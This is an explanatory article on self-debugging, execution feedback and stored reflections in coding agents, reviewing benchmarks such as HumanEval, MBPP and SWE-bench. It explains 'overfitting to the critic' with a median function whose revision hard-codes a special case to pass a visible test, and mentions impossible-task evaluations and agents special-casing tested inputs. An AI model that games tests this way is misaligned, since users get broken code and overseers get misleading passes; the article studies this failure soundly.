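# Self-debugging and written reflection in coding agents without retraining: gains, limits and overfitting to the critic

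## What a revision loop is and how it differs from picking the best of many samples

A coding agent is software that uses a language model to write and change programs. In a revision loop, the model writes a program, receives feedback such as an error from running the code, and uses both the old version and the feedback to write a new one. The loop doesn't change the model itself. Papers also call this process self-debugging, self-refinement or iterative repair. The main alternative is to have the model write several programs independently and keep the best one. Researchers disagree about when revision beats that simpler method. They also ask whether the revised program does what the user wanted or only passes the checks that the loop ran.

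### Weights, context and the software around the model

A language model is a large neural network that produces text in small pieces called tokens. Its weights are numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network act on one another, and training adjusts them over a very large body of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed when someone gives the model an input and it generates an output, a process that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls inference.

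The context, however, changes from one answer to the next. It is all the text the model receives before it writes, including the instructions, the task, the contents of files, earlier messages and the output of commands. A model with a failed program and an error message in its context will write something different from the same model with only the task. A revision loop works entirely through this difference. The model learns nothing lasting, so the effect ends when the text leaves the context.

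An agent's job is largely to manage this text. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent does this. The software sends the model a prompt, and the model either gives a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a terminal command. The software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model stops requesting tools. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists what its agent might do when a user types "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again.

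The prompt grows with every pass, but the model's context window limits the total number of tokens in its input and output. As they near this limit, both agents replace the conversation with a shorter summary, which can lose detail. A new Claude Code session starts without the old conversation but loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of a notes file that the agent has written for itself. These notes can serve as reflection memory, in which the agent stores written lessons from failed attempts and adds them to the context of later ones without changing the model's weights.

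### One function and two repairs

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. That is the middle value once the list is in order or, for a list of even length, the average of the two middle values. The model writes this:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

Python counts positions from zero, and `//` divides and rounds down, so a list of five has its middle element at position 2. The function is right for every list of odd length. The agent also has a visible test, meaning one that it can run or see while it revises. The test requires `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5`. The function returns the element at position 2, which is 3, and the run ends in a traceback, Python's account of where a program stopped and why:

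```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "test_median.py", line 4, in <module>
    assert result == 2.5, f"expected 2.5, got {result}"
AssertionError: expected 2.5, got 3
```

This is execution feedback, which is whatever running the program returns, such as an error message, a failed assertion or a trace of variable values. Some loops give the model only this. Others add a critique that explains in ordinary language what is wrong and how to fix it. In this example, the critique might say, "A list of even length has two middle elements. Return their average, not the upper one." The same model, another model or a person can write the critique.

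The next version might follow that advice:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    n = len(xs)
    if n % 2 == 0:
        return (xs[n // 2 - 1] + xs[n // 2]) / 2
    return xs[n // 2]
```

Or it might be this:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    if len(xs) == 4:
        return 2.5
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

Both versions pass the visible test. They differ on a held-out test, which the evaluator hides from the agent and uses only to judge the result. One such test is `median([5, 1]) == 3`. The averaging version sorts the list to `[1, 5]` and returns 3. The version with the special case skips it because the list has length 2, and returns 5, the same wrong answer as the first draft.

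The critic is the test suite, compiler, language model or person that judges the program inside the loop, and in this example it is a single test. The critic's verdict is the proxy score, which went from fail to pass for both revisions. True quality is how well the program does what the user wanted. It rose with the proxy score in the averaging version, but in the other version it barely moved, and for some inputs it fell. For `[2, 2, 2, 2]`, the first draft correctly returned 2, but that revision returns 2.5.

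Overfitting to the critic is revision that raises the proxy score while true quality stays the same or falls. It requires no intention to cheat. When the context contains the error "expected 2.5, got 3", a very short edit that adds a special case for lists of four can remove it.

Held-out tests only approximate true quality. All three versions, including the broken draft, would pass `median([3, 1, 2]) == 2`, and both revisions would pass `median([4, 3, 2, 1]) == 2.5`. How much a test set can detect depends on which inputs it covers. HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 Python problems, came with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that an extended version, HumanEval+, adds roughly 764 to each. Tests can also reject correct code. The developers of Trae, a coding tool from ByteDance, point out that a correct change to a large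 project may fail some of the project's existing tests because those tests need updating.

### Selection, resampling and pass@k

Selection, which papers call best-of-n or reranking, means drawing several independent programs and keeping the one that passes the tests or scores highest. The same prompt can produce different programs because the model normally chooses each token at random, according to probabilities it has computed. Resampling means trying again from the original prompt, without adding the failed attempt to it. Resampling produces the candidates that selection chooses among, so an agent that resamples one program at a time and stops at the first one that passes is doing both.

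The standard measure for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. If each program passes a given problem's tests with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3 and k = 5, the chance that all five programs fail is 0.7^5, or about 0.17, so pass@5 is about 0.83. Five more programs would raise it to about 0.97, a gain of only 0.14.

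The formula applies to a single problem. A benchmark averages over many problems, and the average p does not determine the average pass@k. If a model solves one problem 60% of the time and never solves another, the mean p is again 0.3, but pass@5 is 0.99 on the first and 0 on the second, which averages to about 0.49. Resampling helps only on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

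Nobody knows p exactly, either. Putting an observed pass rate into the formula gives a biased estimate, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that released HumanEval, warn. Their remedy is to draw n programs, with n at least as large as k, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Say 3 of 10 programs pass. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 21 of them contain no passing program, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The shortcut would have given 0.83 from the same data, and on average the shortcut comes out too low.

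Pass@k measures the best of k programs as chosen by an oracle that already has the tests, as Chen and colleagues state. A programmer has no such oracle. If each of five candidates is correct with probability p = 0.3, picking one blindly succeeds 30% of the time, a perfect picker succeeds 83% of the time, and a real critic will usually fall somewhere between. If one candidate averages the middle elements and another returns 2.5 for every list of four, the visible test cannot distinguish them.

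### What changes when the model sees its failure

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two methods by whether they act on the model's input or its outputs. Revision adds text to the input, which shifts the probabilities of everything the model might write, while selection leaves the input unchanged and chooses among the outputs.

A revised program is therefore not an independent draw, and 1 − (1 − p)^k no longer applies. Write q₂ for the chance that the second version passes given that the first one failed, q₃ for the chance that the third passes given that the first two failed, and so on. The chance of a pass within k versions is

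1 − (1 − p)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃) … (1 − q_k)

If every q equals p, the loop's success rate is just pass@k, and the feedback has not helped. In an invented example, p stays at 0.3 and the loop allows five versions. The loop then succeeds 96% of the time if each revision passes with probability 0.5, but only about 63% of the time if that probability is 0.15. Plain resampling would succeed 83% of the time.

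An error message narrows down where the fault lies, which should raise q. But the old program is also in the context, and when its basic approach is wrong, the model may keep patching it instead of trying another, which could lower q. Snell and colleagues started from a similar hunch that revision suits easier problems, where the first try is probably close, and that fresh samples suit harder ones, where the model may need a different approach.

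The q in the formula is the chance of passing the visible test, not the chance of being right. A loop that always responds to the traceback with `return 2.5` has a q of 1, even though the program is wrong. Selection would accept the same program, but a model working from the original prompt is unlikely to write it unless the prompt quotes the test. Theorists formalize this difference as how much optimization pressure each method puts on a flawed score.

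A fair comparison also needs to give each method the same number of programs or the same number of tokens. The choice matters because five revisions and five fresh samples are both five programs, but the model has to read the old code and feedback before each revision, and a model also has to generate any written critique. When choosing among answers, counting votes uses no further model tokens, but asking a model to judge an answer can take as much compute as producing another one, as *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) notes. Fresh samples can also all run at once, while each revision has to wait for the one before.

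Real systems combine revision loops with selection among many samples. *CodeMonkeys* (2025), a system from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab that repairs reported faults in real software projects, runs many loops in parallel on each fault. Each loop revises its code and its own test script for up to eight rounds. The system collects ten candidates per fault, narrows them to three using votes by the model-written tests, and picks the winner after a further round of checking. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) switches between the methods as it runs, though on reasoning problems and not on code. It revises an answer until a revision reproduces it word for word, then uses the remaining computation for a fresh sample that sees none of the earlier answers. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selects among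 whole teams of collaborating agents and keeps the best team's result.

A single sample from a current agent often contains a good deal of revision. When a paper reports that selection beat revision, it matters whether the samples were single programs or complete agent runs.

### The evidence and what each kind can show

The simplest studies measure a benchmark score before and after feedback. This can show that the score rises, but not whether five fresh samples would have raised it as much, or whether the newly passing programs solve the problem in general or only handle the tested cases. Many of the best-known studies date from before 2025 and used much weaker models, so their figures are out of date.

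Studies of reflection memory test whether a stored note such as "check lists of even length" helps on a later attempt, and researchers can check the run logs to see whether the agent acted on it. Matched-budget experiments compare revision with resampling, which is the only way to tell what the feedback contributed. Experiments on the critique keep the loop fixed and vary the feedback, using the bare traceback, the model's own explanation, or an explanation from a stronger model or a person. These experiments can show whether the bottleneck is finding the fault or fixing it.

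Researchers can use theory to predict when true quality should stop improving as a proxy score rises, but the predictions are only as reliable as their assumptions about how the score errs. Held-out tests measure the gap between the score and true quality directly, but only on the inputs they cover.

In an impossible task, the experimenter changes the visible test so that it contradicts the request, for example by requiring `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 7` while the description still asks for a median. No program that follows the description can pass, so every pass is a case of overfitting. Such tasks don't measure how often an agent overfits when a correct solution could pass.

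There may be no test for some qualities, such as whether code is readable or a web page looks right, and a language model often serves as the critic. A high score from that critic is weak evidence by itself, so quality has to be checked with human ratings or another measure not used in the loop.

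## Before-and-after benchmarks: feeding execution results back to the model

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for before-and-after studies. (Its lead author is not the Chen of the HumanEval paper.) Its scores are dated because they come from Codex, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarCoder, but its comparison of several kinds of feedback still helps to explain newer results.

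### The Self-Debugging loop

In Chen and colleagues' method, Self-Debugging, the prompt contains a few worked examples of debugging for the model to imitate (few-shot prompting). The model writes a program, the software runs it, and the model then explains the code line by line in ordinary language. Chen and colleagues compare this to "rubber duck" debugging, in which a programmer explains code to a toy duck until the mistake becomes obvious. Unit tests or the model itself then provide a verdict. If the verdict is "wrong", the model revises the program and the cycle repeats until the verdict is "correct" or ten turns have passed. Most successful runs ended within three turns.

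The paper illustrates the loop with a problem from Spider, a benchmark for turning questions into SQL database queries. The task is to find customers who have both an "On Road" order and a "Shipped" order. The first query joins the two conditions with `OR`, so it returns customers with either kind. The model describes what the query does, compares that with the question, and judges the query wrong. The second query uses `AND` and returns an empty table, because no single order can have both statuses. The model identifies this conflict in its next explanation. The third query finds the two groups of customers separately and keeps those in both, and the model judges it correct.

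Spider has no unit tests, so the model writes, explains and judges the queries itself. It does receive some execution feedback, namely the first two rows of the table that each query returns.

### Kinds of execution feedback

Self-Debugging comes in four versions. With a bare verdict, the model learns only that its code is wrong and is asked to fix it. Unit-test feedback adds the failing test and what the program returned, or the traceback if it crashed. For the faulty `median` function from the previous section, the model would see that the function returned 3 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` when the test required 2.5. In the third version, the model explains each line of its code. In the fourth, it simulates a run by writing out what it thinks each line does to a particular input.

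Chen and colleagues call this last kind a trace, but the model makes it up without seeing any intermediate values. A real trace comes from a tool that records the variables while the program runs. For `median`, it might look like this:

```python
def median(xs):               # xs = [1, 2, 3, 4]
    xs = sorted(xs)           # xs = [1, 2, 3, 4]
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]   # index 2, returns 3
```

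Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, rank these signals by how much they can reveal. Suppose the fault lies in one of n lines, all equally likely. Finding it takes log₂ n bits of information, or 5 bits for a program of 32 lines. Call the faulty line L, the pass/fail verdict b, the returned value y and the full trace τ. For a fixed program and test, the trace determines the returned value, and the returned value determines the verdict. It follows that

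I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

where I(L; o) is the number of bits by which seeing o reduces the uncertainty about L, on average. A verdict can supply at most one bit. The inequality limits what a trace can add, but a model may not be able to use all of it, and a long trace can bury the line that matters.

The model's own explanation isn't in this chain because it contains no new observation. It may still help, as working out a sum on paper does, but it can be wrong. Adnan and Kuhn calculate that a model simulating each step correctly with probability 0.98 gets through 50 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time.

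The kind of failure also matters. A crash usually stops the program near the fault, but the error from a failed assertion gives the line of the test, regardless of where the fault is. Adnan and Kuhn had four Qwen2.5 models use error messages to repair code for up to five rounds. Assertion failures made up 79% of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, and all of them on HumanEval.

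### What Self-Debugging gained

On Spider, Codex rose from 81.3% to 84.1% with explanations, and by 9 points on the hardest group of questions, where its first queries were often missing only a condition or a column. With feedback that gave only a right-or-wrong verdict, Codex stayed at 81.3%. The paper's summary reports a consistent gain of 2–3%, but only Codex gained that much. With explanations, GPT-3.5 gained 1.1 points, GPT-4 0.4 and StarCoder 0.2. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was worse at following worked examples.

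The gains were larger where the loop had tests. TransCoder asks for translations from C++ to Python and has 560 problems with ten tests each. MBPP has 500 short Python problems with three tests each. These are the percentages solved:

| Feedback | TransCoder, Codex | TransCoder, GPT-4 | MBPP, Codex | MBPP, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 80.4 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 72.8 |
| Bare verdict | 89.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
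| Unit-test result | 91.6 | 88.8 | 69.4 | 80.6 |
| Test result and explanation | 92.5 | 90.4 | 69.8 | 80.4 |
| Test result and hand-simulated trace | 87.9 | 89.5 | 70.8 | 80.2 |

For Codex, most of the improvement came from the verdict alone, which added about 9 of the 12 points gained on TransCoder. GPT-4 on TransCoder is the exception, gaining less than 4 points from the verdict and almost 8 more from the test result. Explanations added about a point on TransCoder and almost nothing on MBPP. Codex did worse on TransCoder with the hand-simulated trace than with the test result alone.

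In one repair, the C++ program subtracted the character `'0'` from a digit to get its numerical value, which Python doesn't allow. The error message gave the line and the two types involved, and the model switched to Python's `ord` function. When told only that its translation was wrong, the model failed to fix it. More than 30% of the successful repairs on TransCoder dealt with similar differences between the two languages.

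Chen and colleagues also ran the loop on these two benchmarks without executing any code. Codex gained at most 3.5 points on TransCoder, and GPT-3.5 gained nothing. When Codex judged its own programs only as right or wrong, its score on MBPP fell from 61.4% to 57.6%, so it must have broken more programs than it fixed. But GPT-4's score on MBPP rose from 72.8% to 76.4%.

The gain of 8 or 9 points on MBPP is better evidence that the code improved than the larger gain of 12 points on TransCoder. On TransCoder, the loop had access to all ten tests used for scoring. The 12 points are therefore a rise in the proxy score, and a program written to pass only those ten cases would have counted as solved. On MBPP, the loop had access to one test and the other two stayed hidden, though two tests don't cover much.

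Self-Debugging can reportedly match baselines that draw more than ten times as many programs. On Spider, one debugged query did as well as selection among 16, and debugging that started from eight samples beat selection among 32. But selection there had no tests to use and could only pick the most common result. On TransCoder, where selection could use the tests, one debugged translation beat selection among five and came close to selection among ten. These figures are counts of programs, not tokens, so the saving in computation was smaller.

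### LDB: recorded values instead of guesses

If a model simulates its own code unreliably, one remedy is to run the code and record the values of its variables. *Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024) introduces LDB, a system that does this. LDB runs the program on a visible test that failed, splits the execution into basic blocks (stretches of code with one way in and one way out), and records the variables before and after each block. If there are more than ten blocks, it keeps only the first and last five. The model then receives the blocks and their recorded values in a single query, judges each block against the task description, and rewrites the program. LDB repeats this until every visible test passes or it has completed ten rounds.

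In one example, the program had to check that a list was in ascending order and that no number appeared more than twice. It wrongly returned False for any list with a repeated number, such as `[1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4]`. The model marked the blocks that compared neighboring numbers as correct. It marked the last block, which counted repeats, as incorrect and changed `> 1` to `> 2`.

On HumanEval, the visible tests were the examples in the task description. On MBPP the loop again used one of the three tests, and on TransCoder it used all of them, so only HumanEval and MBPP had held-out tests.

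Zhong and colleagues reran Self-Debugging from the same initial programs as LDB. With GPT-3.5, the HumanEval score rose from 73.8% to 81.1% with Self-Debugging and to 82.9% with LDB. The MBPP score rose from 67.6% to 74.4% with Self-Debugging and to 76.0% with LDB. LDB beat the better version of Self-Debugging in all nine pairings of three models with three benchmarks, but by only 0.2 to 1.8 points (1.8 points on HumanEval is three problems).

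More detail didn't always help. LDB scored 80.5% when it recorded values after every line and 79.9% when it recorded them only at the start and end of the function. Both scores are below that of Self-Debugging, which recorded no values. This is probably because a single line means little by itself, while checking a whole function at once makes it hard to see where the error began.

Later results on traces are also mixed. *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (2025) found that traces did not consistently beat plain error messages. Traces helped GPT-4 on two of three datasets, but on the third, a failing test alone worked better for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

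For BigCodeBench tasks that the loop with ordinary error messages had failed to repair, Adnan and Kuhn wrote the recorded values into the code as comments, as in the `median` example above. The share of attempts in which the model returned the same program unchanged fell from 28% to 8%. Less feedback again worked better. Tracing the first failing test led to 299 repairs across the four models, compared with 261 when every failing test was traced. On the algorithmic puzzles of LiveCodeBench, traces brought no gain, even on the tests whose inputs the model could see. When a program uses the wrong algorithm, its trace records the steps of that algorithm and doesn't show the right one.

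### Handing the agent a debugger

In these systems, the software controls which values the model sees. A human programmer would instead use a debugger, which can pause the program at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, and print any variable there. *debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives agents pdb, Python's standard debugger. In its demonstration, a program crashes because a table of Titanic passengers has no column called "Price". The agent sets a breakpoint, prints the column names, finds that the column is called "prix", and changes one line. The error message didn't contain that name.

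Yuan and colleagues compared three simple agents. The first could view files, rewrite code and run the tests. The second also had pdb, Python's debugger, from the start, and the third got it only after five rewrites. Each agent was limited to 50 steps and 10 rewrites. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 reported faults from real Python projects, the agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 37.2%, 48.4% and 52.1%. With o1-preview, the scores were 10.7%, 30.2% and 30.8%. GPT-4o dropped from 19.1% to 17.2% when it had pdb from the start, but reached 23.6% when pdb came later. On 133 short coding exercises, the debugger made no clear difference for most models.

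The jump for o1-preview looks too large to credit to the debugger alone. Without pdb, it did worse than the older GPT-4o, which suggests that the basic agent suited o1-preview badly. Some of the gain may also come from an instruction to gather enough information before rewriting, which was in the debugger agents' prompt but not the basic agent's. All three agents could read the tests that decided their scores, which is unusual for SWE-bench. Yuan and colleagues warn that an agent could pass by adding special cases for the tested inputs.

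Human debuggers also suit language models poorly. Each command to step forward or print a value requires another query to the model and returns only a scrap of information. *InspectCoder* (2025) puts a layer of software between agent and debugger to keep track of the session, and reports relative gains of 5.1% and 60.4% over the strongest earlier method. That layer mattered a great deal. Without it, direct use of pdb cut the repair rate from 67.9% to 25.7%, according to Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*

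Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, redesigned the debugger, a tool for dynamic analysis, which means studying a program by running it. Their Agent-centric Debugging Interface (ADI) works with whole function calls. When the agent selects a call, it receives the arguments, the return value, and every line that ran, with the changes each line made to the variables. The agent can also move to the calling function or into a called one, go back to an earlier breakpoint, print a tree of calls, or run an extra statement at a chosen moment.

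One test case was a fault in Astropy, an astronomy library, where a function gave wrong answers for nested models without crashing. An agent without a debugger kept patching the code and getting the same output. An agent with pdb issued 29 commands without clear progress. ADI's call tree showed correct values going into one helper function and a wrong matrix coming out. The trace of that call showed the line that filled part of the matrix with ones instead of copying the existing values.

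Xiang and colleagues tested three versions of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such faults. The official tests stayed hidden, and the agent worked from a script it had written itself to reproduce the fault. These are the percentages resolved:

| Model | No debugger | pdb | ADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.0 | 55.8 | 63.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.4 | 45.0 | 51.2 |
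| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 31.2 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 29.2 | 28.4 | 31.4 |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average cost per task was $1.02 without a debugger, $1.28 with ADI and $1.62 with pdb. Pdb added almost no benefit. The agent tried it in 191 tasks and gave up on it in 53% of them.

This is stronger evidence than most that run-time information helps. Each comparison used the same model and workflow, the tests were held out, and the gain appeared with all four models. When Xiang and colleagues added ADI to two agents built by other groups, the number of resolved tasks rose by 6% to 19%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ADI resolved 62 tasks that the plain agent missed, but the totals imply that it missed 18 that the plain agent resolved.

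### Current models on short programs

All of these models are at least a generation old. Newer ones are much better at predicting what code will do without running it, so a recorded trace helps them less. On CRUXEval, a benchmark that tests whether models can predict the output of very short functions, earlier models were right 46% to 81% of the time and recent reasoning models 93% to 98%. In the calculation above, raising the accuracy per step from 98% to 99.9% raises the chance of 50 correct steps from 36% to 95%.

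Daxerer and colleagues planted 610 single-line faults in solutions to LeetCode programming puzzles and asked agents using Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 to find the faulty line. The agents found 98.2% to 99.9% of the faults from the source code and problem description alone. The researchers then rewrote the programs without changing their behavior, for example by renaming variables or restructuring loops. This made it less likely that the agents were recalling familiar code, and accuracy was still 96.7% to 99.9%.

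Encouraging the agents to run the code and use a debugger raised scores on the rewritten programs by 2.1 points for Luna 6 and 1.3 for Qwen 3.8, but did not change Sol 6.1's score. It also used 15 to 27 times as many tokens. When the tools were optional, the agents opened the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs. More often, they wrote a short script, ran the program on an input they chose and looked at the output, which gave them most of the benefit.

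These programs were short, with exact descriptions and one fault each, and the agents only had to find the fault. In a large project, the hard part is often working out which of many functions produced a bad value, and ADI helped with that. It is not known whether ADI would help a late-2026 model as much as it helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### The extra attempt

Some of these gains may come from the extra attempts rather than the feedback. On TransCoder, the Self-Debugging score couldn't have gone down, because the loop replaced only failing programs and the same tests decided the final result. Even a meaningless sentence of feedback would have changed the prompt and given the model another chance at a different program. The differences between the rows of the Self-Debugging table are more informative than the rise from the first row, because every kind of feedback had the same limit of ten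 turns.

The comparisons with and without a debugger are less exposed to this problem, since both agents could revise. The failure of pdb also shows that spending more money in the loop wasn't enough by itself. But Xiang and colleagues didn't test whether spending the extra 26 cents per task on fresh runs of the plain agent would have helped as much.

Before-and-after comparisons lack a control for resampling, which means generating new programs without feedback. Zhong and colleagues did plot resampling next to their loops on HumanEval, and after the third round Self-Debugging followed a similar curve. In Adnan and Kuhn's tests on BigCodeBench, an ordinary repair loop solved 71.9% of tasks, averaged over the four models. Running the failed tasks again with traces as feedback raised this to 78.4%, a gain of 6.5 points. Generating six new programs for each failed task, with no feedback, raised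 it to 76.8%, a gain of 4.9 points.

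## Reflections stored across attempts: first results, log studies and reruns

The loops in the previous section use each error to write the next version of the program but save no lesson from it. An agent with reflection memory saves a written note for later attempts. Reflexion, the best-known early method, dates from 2023, and the models it was tested with are long out of date. Researchers have since reanalyzed its logs, repeated its experiments and built systems that carry such notes from one task to the next.

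### Reflexion applied to programming

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the agent into an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection step that turns the score into a written lesson.

For programming, the actor writes a function, and the evaluator is a set of unit tests that the model writes from the task description. The software discards any test that isn't valid code and keeps at most six. The benchmark's own tests are held out until the agent submits a program. This is stricter than Self-Debugging, whose loop could use scoring tests.

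The procedure is:

```
tests = up to 6 self-written tests
memory = []
program = actor(task)
results = run(program, tests)

while some test fails and attempts remain:
    lesson = reflect(program, results, memory)
    add lesson to memory, keeping only the newest Ω lessons
    program = actor(task, program, results, memory)
    results = run(program, tests)

submit program
```

Shinn and colleagues usually set Ω, the maximum number of lessons in memory, between 1 and 3 to fit the small context windows of the time. For programming, they set it to 1.

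For the faulty `median` function, the second prompt would contain the old code, the test results and a note to average the two middle elements. Because the memory holds only one lesson, the third attempt's prompt would no longer include that note. Reflexion for code is therefore close to an ordinary revision loop with a written critique.

### Self-written tests and their mistakes

On HumanEval, Reflexion scored 91.0%, compared with 80.1% for a single program from GPT-4. On MBPP it scored 77.1%, which was 3 points worse than GPT-4 alone. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the self-written tests. These are percentages, and the Rust version of HumanEval contains only its 50 hardest problems:

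| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | Reflexion | Wrong, among programs that passed the self-written tests | Right, among programs that failed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80 | 91 | 1 | 40 |
| MBPP, Python | 80 | 77 | 16 | 59 |
| HumanEval, Rust | 60 | 68 | 13 | 37 |
| MBPP, Rust | 71 | 75 | 16 | 51 |

A model that misinterprets a task can make the same mistake in its code and its tests. If the function returns 3 as the median of `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and the test expects 3, the broken function passes and the loop stops. This kind of false pass was much more common on MBPP (16.3%) than on HumanEval (1.4%), and Shinn and colleagues blame it for the weaker MBPP result.

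False passes explain why the loop gained little on MBPP, but not why its score fell below GPT-4's. When a wrong first draft passes, the agent submits the same program it would have submitted without a loop. The score can fall only if the agent breaks correct programs or starts from worse drafts. The last column makes it plausible that the agent broke correct programs, since most of the MBPP programs that failed the self-written tests were correct. After each such failure, the agent tries to repair working code. MBPP in Rust had the same rate of false passes and still gained about 4 points.

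Shinn and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time on the 50 Rust problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With reflection but no tests, the agent solved only 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was right and kept editing it. With tests but no reflection, it solved 60%, the same as GPT-4 alone. The tests and the compiler caught errors, but the revisions didn't fix them. With both, it solved 68%.

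The version with tests but no reflection also got to try again, so it is the paper's closest control for the extra attempts. But each of these 8-point gaps amounts to four problems, and in the Self-Debugging results for GPT-4 on MBPP, explanations added nothing to the gain from test results. A placebo-controlled experiment with reflection as one arm is a better test and belongs with the matched-budget studies.

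*MAR* (2025) reran Reflexion on HumanEval and again found a gain. GPT-4 rose from 81.7% to 89.4% with at most one reflection and one retry per problem. The retry solved roughly 13 of the 30 or so problems that failed at first, though a fresh second sample would have solved some of them too. The method needs a capable model. With starchat-beta, a small open model, Shinn and colleagues measured 26% on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion.

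### Frozen memory in the logs

A stored reflection is useful only if its diagnosis is right. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, went through the run logs in the public Reflexion repository to see how often the agent kept writing the same wrong one. Their Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR) takes the reflections r₁ to rₙ from one task and computes

RRR = (number of rᵢ with i ≥ 2 and sim(rᵢ, rⱼ) ≥ 0.85 for some j < i) / (n − 1)

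where sim runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the characters of two texts match. The rate is 0 if every reflection is new and 1 if every reflection after the first nearly copies an earlier one. Dixit and colleagues call the memory frozen when the rate is at least 0.5.

By this measure, memory froze on 4 of 23 HumanEval problems. One of them, HumanEval/32, requires finding a point where a polynomial equals zero. The model's program used binary search, which narrows the range between a lower and an upper bound around the answer, but it ran forever. All nine reflections attributed this to the program not updating the two bounds. None identified which input caused the endless loop or why the bounds failed to meet.

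The RRR for this problem was 0.50, meaning only four of the eight later reflections counted as near-copies, even though all nine reflections contained the same diagnosis. The metric compares wording, so it can miss a wrong idea that the model keeps rephrasing. It would also count a correct diagnosis that the model repeated because it had failed to act on it.

Memory froze more often when the agent learned only whether it had passed or failed. This happened in 32% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores (16 of 50), and 82% in WebShop, a simulated online store (55 of 67), compared with 17% on HumanEval. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. Dixit and colleagues argue that the model has to guess why it failed when it sees only the verdict, whereas a failed assertion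 gives it something specific to explain. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ in many ways besides feedback.

Frozen tasks also took longer to solve, which could mean that they were harder. To test this, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 frozen ALFWorld tasks and wiped the memory before every attempt. The agent solved two on the first try. With memory, those two had taken seven and eight attempts, so the stored reflections had probably slowed the agent down.

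The agent did not solve the other 14 tasks within ten attempts, even without memory. This result is hard to interpret because the paper contradicts itself about the original runs. It gives an average of 7.6 attempts to solve the frozen tasks but also states that the agent solved none of them within ten. If the average is right, memory may have helped on some of these tasks.

Dixit and colleagues also tried to repair the reflections. Instead of asking the model to work out what had gone wrong, their software copied the failing assertion and the type of error from the test output into the reflection prompt. All 18 reflections that followed mentioned the error. Yet the number of solved problems stayed at two of four. The agent newly solved HumanEval/84 but failed HumanEval/77, which it had solved before. (The paper's text lists HumanEval/84 as a failure in one place, but its table of results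 and another passage count it as solved.)

The average RRR on the four problems fell from 0.59 to 0.44, which Dixit and colleagues take as a sign that the fix unfreezes memory. But the whole drop comes from two problems that the agent solved on its first try, before it had written any reflection, so the fix can't have caused it. On the two problems where the agent did reflect, repetition rose from 0.50 to 0.75 (HumanEval/32) and from 0.50 to 1.00 (HumanEval/77), so the model could cite the right error and still repeat itself.

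The logs come from GPT-3.5, so these rates don't describe current agents. GPT-4o-mini, a later but still old model, named the correct object in all 142 of its reflections on the frozen ALFWorld tasks, compared with none of GPT-3.5's 121, but GPT-4o-mini still solved only two of the 16 tasks. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) found that reminding a recent coding agent based on a small Gemma 4 model of its last finding made no measurable difference.

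Outside programming, wrong diagnoses were still common in models from 2025. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B on recordings of agents in games, shopping and travel planning. Both models nearly always detected that something had gone wrong, but they identified the right steps and the right cause in fewer than 30% of recordings. For mistakes made in a single step, agents avoided a similar mistake later in 48.5% of cases after a fully correct reflection and in 37.3% otherwise. Identifying the right steps without the right cause did not help. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) used an open-ended task about test questions. Reflection raised the pass rates of all models, but 85% of attempts after reflection repeated the original kind of failure.

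### Memory banks that carry lessons between tasks

Reflexion starts each new problem with an empty memory. A memory bank keeps lessons from earlier tasks and gives them to the agent on later ones. This could save the agent from repeating old mistakes, but a wrong lesson can also spread to tasks where nobody would think to look for it.

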